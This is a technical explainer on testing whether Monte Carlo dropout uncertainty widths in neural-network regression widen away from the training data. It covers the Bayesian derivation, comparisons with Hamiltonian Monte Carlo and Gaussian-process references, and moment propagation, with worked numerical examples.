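# Testing whether dropout-based uncertainty estimates widen away from training data

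## How dropout produces an uncertainty interval

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's prediction. The user runs one input through a trained network many times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how far to trust it. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the method and developed its theory in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It takes little extra work because it can be used on any network already trained with dropout. The spread should be small where the network had plenty of training data and larger where it had little or none. Not every network behaves this way, which is easiest to check on small regression problems where the tester knows the right answer.

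### Regression and dropout

Regression means predicting a number from an input. The training data consist of $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, and the usual assumption is that some true function produced them, with random noise added to each observation. A network with one hidden layer computes, in the notation of Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2 .$$

The weights $W_1$ and offsets $b$ turn the input into a row of hidden units, the fixed non-linear function $\sigma$ acts on each unit, and the weights $W_2$ combine the results into an output. Two common choices for $\sigma$ are the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off for large inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error on the data plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty, called weight decay, makes the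 network less likely to fit the noise.

A network trained this way returns a single number for every input, including inputs far outside the training data. The number alone doesn't show which inputs those are.

Dropout began as another way to help keep a network from fitting the noise. During training, each unit in a layer outputs zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. The program randomly chooses which units to turn off for every training example at every step, and usually multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the layer's average output constant. (Gal and Ghahramani use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their $p$ is $1-p$ here.) At prediction time, the program normally turns dropout off and runs the full network once.

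### From passes to intervals

MC dropout leaves dropout on. One run of the input through the network, with one random choice of dropped units, is a pass. After $T$ passes the user has outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ and computes their mean and variance:

$$m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - m^2 .$$

The standard deviation $s$ is the dropout width. It describes how much the predicted mean moves about as different units drop out, and it contains no observation noise. To describe where a new observation might fall, Gal and Ghahramani add a noise term:

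$$v = s^2 + \frac{1}{\tau} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision of the noise, so $1/\tau$ is its variance. The two parts add because, in the model, a new observation is the output of one pass plus independent Gaussian noise.

The noise level has to come from somewhere. In a toy problem the tester generated the noise and knows it. For real data Gal and Ghahramani derive the identity

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda},$$

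where $l$, the prior length-scale, expresses how quickly the user expects the function to vary (a short length-scale means rapid variation). This ties the noise level to the weight decay, but it leaves the user a free choice of $l$. In their own benchmark runs they fixed $l$ at 0.01 for most datasets and searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data.

Suppose five passes at some input return 2.0, 2.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 2.2, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, so that $1/\tau = 0.25$. (Five is too few for real use, but the arithmetic fits on a line.) The mean is 2.2. The squared deviations from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0, which average to 0.06, so the dropout width is about 0.245. Taking two standard deviations either side, the usual rough 95% for a Gaussian, gives two different intervals:

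| Interval | Variance | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, for the true function | 0.06 | 0.245 | 1.71 to 2.69 |
| Prediction interval, for a new observation | 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31 | 0.557 | 1.09 to 3.31 |

Some software divides by $T-1$ instead of $T$, which would raise the width here to 0.274, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of passes. The Gaussian assumption matters more. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution of pass outputs to have many peaks, and say that the mean and variance capture only a small part of it.

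The two variances in the table correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true function, which more data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter of observations around that function, and collecting more observations of the same kind does not reduce it. Gal avoids the popular labels "reducible" and "irreducible" because a more precise instrument would reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. He also counts uncertainty about the model's structure as epistemic. The dropout width can capture almost none of that structural uncertainty, because all the passes come from one architecture and one training run.

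The test should track the dropout width. Suppose the dropout width in the example doubled to 0.49 because the input had moved away from the data. The confidence interval would also double, but the prediction interval would widen by only about a quarter, because its standard deviation would rise from 0.557 to 0.70. Prediction intervals can therefore look nearly constant in width on a plot even where the epistemic part has changed a lot.

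A common mistake is to take percentiles of the passes without adding noise and call the result a prediction interval. Hong and Baker (2025) do this in *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting*, which forecasts weekly hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus in 34 US states. They run 50 passes for each week, take the 2.5% and 97.5% percentiles of the outputs, and report "95% prediction intervals". Their formula has no noise term, and they introduce the procedure as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so they have computed a confidence interval, and the equation itself is labelled CI. Weekly counts scatter around their expected value, and an interval that omits this scatter will tend to miss more than 5% of them. In the worked example, the interval from 1.71 to 2.69 would contain only about 62% of new observations even if every assumption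 of the model held. Hong and Baker describe their calibration as empirically reasonable, but the three evaluation metrics they define assess only the central forecast.

The mistake can make a test too strict or too lenient. A network whose epistemic uncertainty is fine will fail if its noise-free intervals are checked against noisy observations. Checking full prediction intervals against the true function can pass a network whose dropout width is much too small, because the noise term widens the interval.

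Atila and Spence (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compute the aleatoric and epistemic parts separately. Their network predicts how buildings move in earthquakes, and each pass outputs a mean and a noise variance. Over 50 passes, they average the noise variances to get the aleatoric part, take the variance of the means as the epistemic part, and add the two to get the total. This replaces the constant $1/\tau$ with a noise level that can differ from input to input. Their simulated data contain no noise, so they use "aleatoric" mainly for the error of a model that cannot represent the true response. A better model could reduce that error, so it is epistemic by the definition above.

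### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani offer a Bayesian explanation of why switching units off at random should measure uncertainty about a function.

In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the settings $\omega$ of the network's weights that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each setting. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior:

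$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)} .$$

Each setting of the weights defines a curve, so the posterior is a collection of curves, each weighted by how well it agrees with both the prior and the data. The curves with high weight must run close together near the data but can differ more away from it. Their spread at an input is the epistemic uncertainty there, so the interval should widen away from the data.

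For a neural network nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because the denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. A variational approximation replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ from some manageable family, and picks the member of the family closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

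$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big) .$$

The first term is small when $q$ favours weights that fit the data. The second keeps $q$ from straying far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani's step was to choose as $q$ the distribution that dropout itself generates. Take a matrix of ordinary weights $M_i$ for each layer, and set each of its columns to zero with probability $p$. The random matrix that results is one draw from $q$, and the entries of the $M_i$ are what the minimisation adjusts. They then estimate the integral with a single random draw for each data point, which, for Gaussian noise, turns the first term into the squared error of a network running with dropout. The KL term becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared weights. After division by $\tau N$, and leaving out constants and a similar penalty on the offsets,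 the objective reads

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2 \;+\; \sum_i \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M_i\|^2 .$$

This is the ordinary loss for training with dropout and weight decay. Setting the coefficient of $\|M_i\|^2$ equal to $\lambda$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the earlier identity for the noise precision. On this reading, training a network with dropout before every weight layer also fits an approximate posterior, and each pass uses weights sampled from it.

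This posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a covariance function sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next. The network's $\sigma$ determines the covariance function. One can also read the same construction as approximate inference in a Bayesian neural network, which is a network with a prior on its weights.

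This guarantees less about the interval than the paper's word "equivalent" might suggest. The argument shows that dropout training searches for the best member of a particular family, but not that the best member is any good. The family is narrow because each column of weights is either at its trained value or at zero, and the user normally fixes the probability of zero in advance (some later versions learn it). There is also a technical gap, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) discuss in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Their approximation to the KL term assumes many hidden units. The term also goes to infinity if the two states of a column are exact points, so they give each point a tiny width, at the limit of what the computer can represent.

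The appendix describes the dropout model as "not calibrated", since its uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data values and can have a different scale on different datasets. A standard deviation of 5 may therefore be alarming in one model and unusually small in another. The appendix adds that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior lies in the chosen family. The direction of the KL divergence makes this likely, because it penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and only mildly for ignoring places where the posterior has some. As a result, the approximation tends to cover only part of the posterior and be too narrow.

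### The carbon dioxide example

The best-known illustration of MC dropout comes from the extrapolation experiment in the 2016 paper. Gal and Ghahramani took about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, centred and normalised them, and trained networks on the earlier part of the record. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU or tanh units and a dropout rate of 0.1 or 0.2. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw the figures, but judged that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The shaded band covers two standard deviations either side of the mean, which they describe as 95% confidence.

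None of the models continued the yearly cycle beyond the training data. At a marked point far to the right, the ReLU network with dropout switched off predicted 0, which the authors call clearly not sensible, with no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the same network's mean was also wrong there, but it had a wide uncertainty band. A Gaussian process fitted for comparison behaved similarly. The authors concluded that the larger standard deviation expresses the model's uncertainty about the point.

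With tanh units, the band stayed bounded however far the input moved from the data. The paper plots this band at eight standard deviations to make it visible, whereas the other panels use two, so it looks four times as wide as it would on their scale. The paper attributes the difference between ReLU and tanh to the covariance functions that the two kinds of unit correspond to. The shape of the units also explains it. With a given set of units dropped, a ReLU network's output is a chain of straight segments, the last of which continues indefinitely. Two passes generally end in lines with different slopes, which move apart steadily with distance. A tanh network's output levels off instead. The widening in the ReLU figure would therefore have appeared for almost any dataset, and it is weak evidence that the width is right at any particular distance.

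In the tanh networks, a dropout rate of 0.1 gave a smaller width than 0.2 early in training, but the two widths were almost the same by the end. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that the width was converging to that of the underlying Gaussian process. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one dataset, and they did not compute the Gaussian process's width for comparison.

The noise had almost no effect on these plots. The appendix gives a noise precision of $10^5$, a standard deviation of about 0.003 on the normalised scale, so the confidence and prediction intervals would look the same. Its authors describe the experiment as qualitative. It showed that the band can widen away from the data, but not whether it widens by the right amount.

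### What the width should do

Researchers still use the method. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) call it "computationally efficient and widely adopted", and use it to measure epistemic uncertainty in a network that sorts galaxies by shape and will be given kinds of object that were not in its training data. *An Approximate Bayesian Deep Learning Approach for Uncertainty-aware Differential Emission Measure Estimates* (2026) applies it to a problem closer to regression, estimating how much hot gas the Sun's outer atmosphere holds at each temperature. The paper states that the spread of predictions across passes "directly reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty".

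If it does, the dropout width should behave in four ways, each of which a tester can check separately:

- It should be narrow where training data is dense, because the data there leave little room for the function to vary.
- At a given input it should get narrower as data is added. With a fixed dropout rate this turns out to be a serious difficulty, since the width need not depend on the amount of data at all.
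- It should be wider in a gap between two groups of training points than at the groups themselves. The literature calls this in-between uncertainty, and "gap uncertainty" is a plainer name for it.
- It should be wider beyond the last training point than among the data, and by an amount that reflects how little the data say about the function out there.

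## Choosing the standard that the width is compared with

A tester can't say whether a dropout width of 0.05 in the middle of a data gap is too small or about right without first deciding what the width should be. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty has no objective ground truth on real data, so researchers usually judge estimates indirectly, for example by how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of input.

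These indirect tests disagree. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, scored fourteen methods on datasets with repeated human labels, and some methods ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another. They conclude that researchers must state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. Part of the problem is that "epistemic uncertainty" has several conflicting definitions in the literature, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds.

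### Four standards

On a toy regression problem the tester has more to work with. Suppose MC dropout gives a width of 0.02 at the training points and 0.05 in the middle of a gap, where its mean prediction is 0.08 away from the true function. Suppose also that exact Bayesian inference for the same network gives a standard deviation of 0.5 there. Whether the dropout width is acceptable depends on the standard:

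| Standard | Comparison in the gap | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior of the same model | Width 0.05, reference 0.5 | No, ten times too narrow |
| Known true function | Interval of ±0.10, true function 0.08 away | Yes, for this one dataset |
| Size of the actual errors | Width 0.05, error 0.08 | Roughly |
| Width rises with distance from data | 0.05 in the gap, 0.02 at the data | Yes |

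A network that matches the reference posterior at every input approximates Bayesian inference well for that model. But the model itself may be bad, and then even an accurate approximation gives bad uncertainty estimates.

The second standard, which doesn't depend on the Bayesian derivation, is how often the interval contains the true function. To measure this, the tester draws many datasets from one known function, retrains on each, and counts how many of the resulting intervals contain the function's value at each input. If 95% intervals do so about 95% of the time at every input, they are reliable for that function and that way of collecting data, though perhaps not for others. Exact Bayesian inference guarantees this rate only on average over functions drawn from the prior, not for any particular function.

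A width can also match the spread of a network's predictions and still fail this standard, because the predictions may all be wrong in the same direction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with a function that oscillates quickly on the left of its range, where the data have almost no noise. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights. Regularisation kept the ensemble from learning the oscillations, but its epistemic estimate there stayed low, and it attributed part of the error to noise. For example, if a prediction is 0.3 too high on average and has a standard deviation of 0.1 across datasets, an interval of two standard deviations on either side would contain the truth only about 16% of the time, even though 0.1 is the correct spread.

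The third standard asks whether the width matches the size of the errors. If the prediction is $m$ and the true value is $f$, the expected squared error on a new observation is the noise variance plus $(m-f)^2$. The second part is the regret, the error that a perfect predictor would have avoided. For a Bayesian whose prediction is the posterior mean,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m-f)^2 \mid \text{data}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{data}),$$

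so the squared width is a forecast of the regret. Paplhám and colleagues build their own evaluation on this link. A width that meets the standard is useful for deciding which predictions to reject. But the result holds only for the kind of input in the test set, and a test set drawn from the same places as the training data has no points in the gap.

The last standard, that the width should only rise with distance from the data, is weak. A network with a width of 0.001 at the data and 0.002 far away would meet it. A ReLU network meets it almost automatically beyond the last data point, as in the carbon dioxide example. But the standard is easy to check, and a flat width is a good reason to investigate further.

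### Two reference posteriors

The first standard needs a very good approximation to the exact posterior, and there are two usual choices.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights. It avoids the intractable integral because it needs only the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is easy to compute. The program treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push and uses the gradient to simulate its motion over many small steps. It then either accepts the end point or returns to the starting point, with a probability that corrects for errors in the steps. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the true posterior. The reference width is the standard deviation of the network's output across these samples.

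Sampling the posterior of a large network takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors, and their run on one image dataset took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass through the training data). To check that the sampler had settled, they compared the variance within each of several independent runs with the variance of all the runs pooled. The resulting statistic, $\hat{R}$, should be close to 1. It was very large for some individual weights but below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, which matter more for a test of width.

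HMC is much easier to run on toy networks, though still not trivial. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) drew 250,000 samples for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and a million for a network with two hidden layers. They did not run HMC on deeper networks because they had difficulty ensuring convergence. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) reports that samples for ReLU networks may become slightly less reliable after about seven layers.

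The other reference is a Gaussian process. The output of a layer is a sum of contributions from its units, and if the weights are independent and suitably scaled, the central limit theorem makes that sum Gaussian as the number of units grows. An infinitely wide network therefore becomes a Gaussian process, whose covariance function, or kernel, $k$ depends on the type of unit and the number of layers. Its posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ has an exact formula:

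$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,\big[K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,x_*) .$$

The first term is the prior variance. The second is the reduction due to the training inputs $X$, where $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of them. In an example with a single training point, the kernel is radial, $k = \exp(-d^2/2l^2)$ for inputs a distance $d$ apart, and the noise variance is 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.10 at the training point, 0.80 one length-scale $l$ away, and practically 1, the prior value, three length-scales away.

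Foong and colleagues compared the two references on a dataset with two clusters of points and found them almost indistinguishable for a network of 50 units. Because the two computations have so little in common, their agreement is good evidence that both are close to the exact posterior.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that, on image classification, MC dropout's predictions were closer to HMC's than a deep ensemble's were. That ranking is over a whole test set, so it doesn't show that the dropout width is right at a particular input of a regression problem.

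### Matching the priors

The prior matters most where there are no data, which is where the test measures the width. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, ran HMC on one small regression problem with two different priors on the weights. Both fitted the data well, but their widths away from the data were vastly different. A dropout network could look badly overconfident or far too cautious if its widths were compared with those from the wrong prior.

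People commonly give every weight and offset an independent N(0,1) prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Foong and colleagues point out that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this produces a prior standard deviation of around 1,000 at the origin, although the user has normalised the data to a scale of about 1. For ReLU units, the growth can be calculated by hand. At the origin only the offsets contribute to the first layer, so the input to each unit has variance 1. A ReLU halves the mean square, the next layer adds up 50 such terms, and its offset adds 1, which gives a variance of 26. Repeating the step gives 651, then about 16,300, and about 407,000 at the output. The standard deviation is the square root of this, roughly 640, which is the same order of magnitude as their figure.

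The remedy is to set the prior variance of each weight to $\sigma_w^2/N_{\text{in}}$, where $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to its layer. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the variances in the same network are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the standard deviation at the origin is about 2.2.

Dropout has no explicit prior to set. It enters through the weight decay, by the identity that Gal and Ghahramani derived. In their model the prior variance of a weight is $1/l^2$, so for a chosen variance $v$ the matching weight decay is

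$$\lambda = \frac{1-p}{2N\tau v} .$$

A layer with 50 inputs and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ has $v = 0.04$. With 100 data points, a dropout rate of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (so $\tau = 100$), its $\lambda$ is about 0.0012. The first layer of a one-dimensional problem has a single input, so its $v$ is 2 and its $\lambda$ is fifty times smaller. Software that applies the same weight decay to every layer cannot match this prior. The type of unit, the number of layers and the assumed noise also have to be the same on both sides of the comparison.

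### The overconfidence ratio

Foong and colleagues summarise the comparison at an input $x$ with the overconfidence ratio,

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{reference}}[f(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{dropout}}[f(x)]}} ,$$

which is the reference standard deviation divided by the dropout width. In the example above, 0.5 divided by 0.05 gives a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1 means agreement, and a ratio below 1 means that dropout is less sure than the reference.

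Both variances must leave out the observation noise. If the tester had included noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, the total standard deviations would be 0.707 and 0.502, and their ratio would drop from 10 to 1.4. The ratio should also be computed at many inputs, because a network can overestimate uncertainty at the data and underestimate it between the groups, and an average would partly hide both errors. Foong and colleagues used 300 points along a line through their two clusters. When they switched to a second, narrower prior, dropout became less overconfident between the clusters and more underconfident at them. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the prior is reported with it.

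### When the reference is a different model

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the dropout width stayed roughly constant where the widths from two Bayesian models grew. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. One Bayesian model was a network of tanh units, sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The other was a Gaussian process with a radial kernel, whose settings they fitted to the data.

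They describe the two Bayesian models as converging to identical posteriors when the layers are large, but this requires the Gaussian process to use the network's own kernel. A radial kernel is not the kernel of a tanh or ReLU network of this kind. Before any data are observed, the radial kernel gives the same standard deviation everywhere, while a wide ReLU network's standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to distance from the origin. The noise assumptions differed too. The dropout network had a fixed weight decay of $10^{-4}$, whereas the Bayesian network had normal priors on its weights and a separate prior on the noise.

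So the experiment cannot separate the effect of dropout from the effects of the units, priors and noise model. It is still good evidence that this dropout network failed the weak standard, because that standard needs no reference. Showing that the approximation was at fault would have required the posterior of the ReLU network itself.

### Exact inference may also fail away from data

All this assumes that the exact posterior is worth copying. D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayesian inference has no intrinsic connection with recognising unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a model allows only two functions, which differ everywhere, a modest amount of data from a limited range is enough to identify the right one. The epistemic uncertainty then vanishes at every input, so the interval does not widen away from the data even though the inference is exact.

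Ordinary linear regression is a less artificial case. With a flat prior and half the data at each of $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the standard deviation of the fitted line at 0 is only 71% of its value at the data. The exact posterior is narrowest in the middle of the gap because the groups on both sides constrain the straight line between them.

A model whose uncertainty widens away from the training data can be less accurate than one whose uncertainty does not. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two Gaussian processes. Uncertainty widened away from the data with a radial kernel but not with a periodic one, yet the periodic kernel had the lower mean squared error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029). Knowing that a function repeats is a good reason to be confident about the next cycle.

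They also found that for wide ReLU networks, the exact uncertainty width did not follow the distribution of the training inputs well, and that HMC on finite networks gave similar results. Bayesian methods can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian methods beat corresponding non-Bayesian ones at detecting unfamiliar images after training on 5,000 examples or fewer.

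A second objection is that an HMC network can predict worse than a conventionally trained one when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that on heavily pixelated images an HMC network was right 44% of the time, against 69% for a single conventionally trained network, although the HMC network was over 5% better on clean images. They trace the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weights have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as the prior. If that pixel is lit in a test image, these random weights disturb the prediction. Conventional training with weight decay avoids this by pushing them to zero.

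In that case the random weights would, if anything, add to the spread, but the averaged prediction would be wrong. The paper attributes MC dropout's good performance under such shifts to its closeness to conventional training, so a less faithful approximation can predict better. Gaussian process regression mostly avoids the problem, which is somewhat reassuring for toy tests that use it as the reference.

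These objections are right about exact inference, but the reference posterior can still be a good standard as long as fidelity to the posterior and usefulness are scored separately. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained networks on a cubic curve with no data between −1 and 1. HMC and a less compute-intensive approximation gave identical mean predictions, but the approximation's uncertainty was far too narrow in the gap. The approximation still had the better test log-likelihood (the average log probability density given to held-out observations, where higher is better), at −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC. Because the mean happened to be close to the true curve, HMC's wider uncertainty lowered its score.

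Test log-likelihood can also be higher when intervals are too wide. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line with a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the highest test log-likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, so a user who chose by score could not rule out a slope of zero, although the exact interval does.

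The width should therefore be compared with a matched reference to test fidelity, and with the true function or the actual errors to test usefulness. On a second dataset, which Yao and colleagues designed to suit the model, 95% prediction intervals from dropout contained 60% of the test observations, while those from HMC, the reference, contained 86%. Dropout was clearly worse, but even intervals identical to HMC's would have contained less than 95% of the observations.

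Plotting the reference first makes sense. On the two-cluster dataset of Foong and colleagues, both HMC and the Gaussian process give markedly wider intervals between the clusters than at them, so a dropout width that stays flat there is a fault of the approximation. Where the reference is flat too, a flat dropout width is a correct approximation, and a user who wants a wider interval needs a different model or prior.

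## The toy regression test with plentiful data

Where training data is dense, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero. In *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020) ran a small regression test under these conditions to show that moment propagation could replace the repeated forward passes of MC dropout. Moment propagation is faster because it calculates the mean and variance caused by dropout layer by layer in a single run. Their test is a good one to run first because it checks the code that produces the uncertainty width before later tests check whether the width is right.

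### Procedure

Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, repeated the test and added the noise level and the length of training. Together the two papers give this recipe:

1. Generate training data with one input, spread densely from −3 to 19, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Train a network with three layers of 256 ReLU units and a single output for 2,000 epochs. Use the squared-error loss and a dropout rate of 0.3 after each dense layer (a layer in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs).
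3. At each of many inputs, run $T = 30$ passes and compute their mean and the dropout width.
4. Compute the same two quantities by moment propagation.
5. Plot the mean plus and minus two widths for both methods, along with the ordinary prediction with dropout off.

Predictions at the same input vary only because different passes drop different units. After training, the weights are fixed, the input is exact, and the program adds no noise to the output, which is the predicted mean. Setting the dropout probability $p$ to zero must therefore give a width of exactly zero, which is a quick check for bugs.

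The noise of 0.1 affects the width only indirectly, through the trained weights. Networks trained from different random starting weights can also differ greatly, and the width leaves out these differences. Djupskås and colleagues trained their small dropout network from four starting points, and its mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, although the dropout width behaved much the same each time.

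Brach and colleagues found that all three predicted means were nearly identical within the training range, which they attributed to having so much data that the epistemic uncertainty was negligible. They describe the widths from sampling and from moment propagation as "comparable", without giving a number. Vertical lines in the 2023 figure mark the two ends of the training range, but the paper does not describe or measure the spread beyond them. The published result therefore concerns agreement between two methods, mostly within the training range.

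### Moment propagation

The method stores two numbers for each unit, its mean $E$ and its variance $V$ across all possible choices of dropped units. $V$ is zero at the input. Each kind of layer then changes both by a fixed rule.

A dropout layer multiplies a unit by 0 with probability $p$ and by 1 otherwise. The new mean and variance are

$$E' = (1-p)\,E, \qquad V' = (1-p)\,V + p(1-p)\,E^2 .$$

The second term of $V'$ is positive even when $V$ is zero, and no other layer creates variance from nothing.

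A dense layer with weights $w_{ij}$ and offsets $b_i$ gives

$$E'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}E_j + b_i, \qquad V'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^2\,V_j .$$

The rule for the mean is exact. The rule for the variance assumes that the incoming units vary independently.

The ReLU needs a further assumption, because its effect depends on the whole distribution of its input. Brach and colleagues take that distribution to be Gaussian. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and $r = E/\sqrt{V}$,

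$$E' = E\,\Phi(r) + \sqrt{V}\,\phi(r), \qquad V' = (E^2+V)\,\Phi(r) + E\sqrt{V}\,\phi(r) - E'^2 .$$

The 2020 paper mistakenly defines $\phi$ as the density of a Gaussian with mean $E$ and variance $V$, and the 2023 paper corrects this. Code that follows the earlier definition can produce negative variances. A correct implementation turns an input with mean 0 and variance 1 into an output with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.

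These formulas leave out the usual rescaling by $1/(1-p)$. *Favour* (Ahle, Karimi and Tang, 2023) includes it, so the mean stays at $E$ and the variance becomes $V + (E^2+V)\,p/(1-p)$. The two conventions are easy to mix up. In a ReLU network with three dropout layers, a rate of 0.3 and no offsets, doing so changes both the output and the width of its uncertainty band by a factor of 2.9.

The order of the layers also matters for moment propagation, where dropout should come after the ReLU. If dropout comes first, the ReLU's input has a spike at zero, and the Gaussian assumption fails however wide the network is. Sampling gives the same result with dropout just before or just after the ReLU, since a zeroed unit stays at zero either way.

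### One unit by hand

Take a unit with the value 2, followed by dropout at a rate of 0.3, a weight of 0.5, an offset of −0.7 and a ReLU. Moment propagation gives:

| After | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.917 |
| Dense layer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.458 |
| ReLU | 0.183 | 0.072 | 0.268 |

This example is small enough to solve exactly. The unit survives with probability 0.7, in which case the dense layer returns 0.3 and the ReLU leaves that unchanged. Dropout removes the unit with probability 0.3, in which case the dense layer returns −0.7 and the ReLU turns that into 0. The exact mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is $0.3\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.137. Moment propagation gives a standard deviation almost twice as large.

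The steps before the ReLU are exact, so the Gaussian assumption causes all of the error. The true distribution has only two values, −0.7 and 0.3, but the Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about a quarter of its probability above 0.3. The ReLU passes these impossible values through unchanged.

A real unit in this network receives 256 inputs, and dropout keeps or removes each of them separately. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian as long as none of them dominates. Suppose the single input of the example becomes $n$ equal ones, with the weights and the offset adjusted so that the mean before the ReLU stays at 0 and the variance at 0.21. Moment propagation then returns 0.268 every time, while the exact answer moves towards it:

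| Number of inputs | Exact standard deviation after the ReLU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.256 |
| 256 | 0.265 |

At 256 inputs the error is about 1%. The argument is older than MC dropout. *On Fast Dropout and its Applicability to Recurrent Networks* (2013) traces it to the "fast dropout" of Wang and Manning, who treated each unit's weighted input as Gaussian for the same reason. *A Deterministic Approximation to Neural SDEs* (2020) describes layers of more than 20 units as wide enough in practice, which fits the table.

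### Correlated units in trained networks

The table assumes independent inputs. This holds after the first dropout layer but usually not after later ones, because units that take input from the same dropped unit are correlated. Brach and colleagues ignore these correlations, arguing that dropout makes them small in deeper layers. Dropout does reduce them. At a rate of 0.3, each dropout layer multiplies a correlation by at most 0.7.

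Small correlations can matter a great deal in a wide layer. If 256 units have equal variances, equal weights and a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, the variance of their sum is $1 + 255 \times 0.01 = 3.55$ times what the independent formula gives, so the true width is almost 1.9 times the calculated one. Many of the covariance terms cancel when the weights have mixed signs, so the correlations cause little error if the weights are random, which they no longer are after training.

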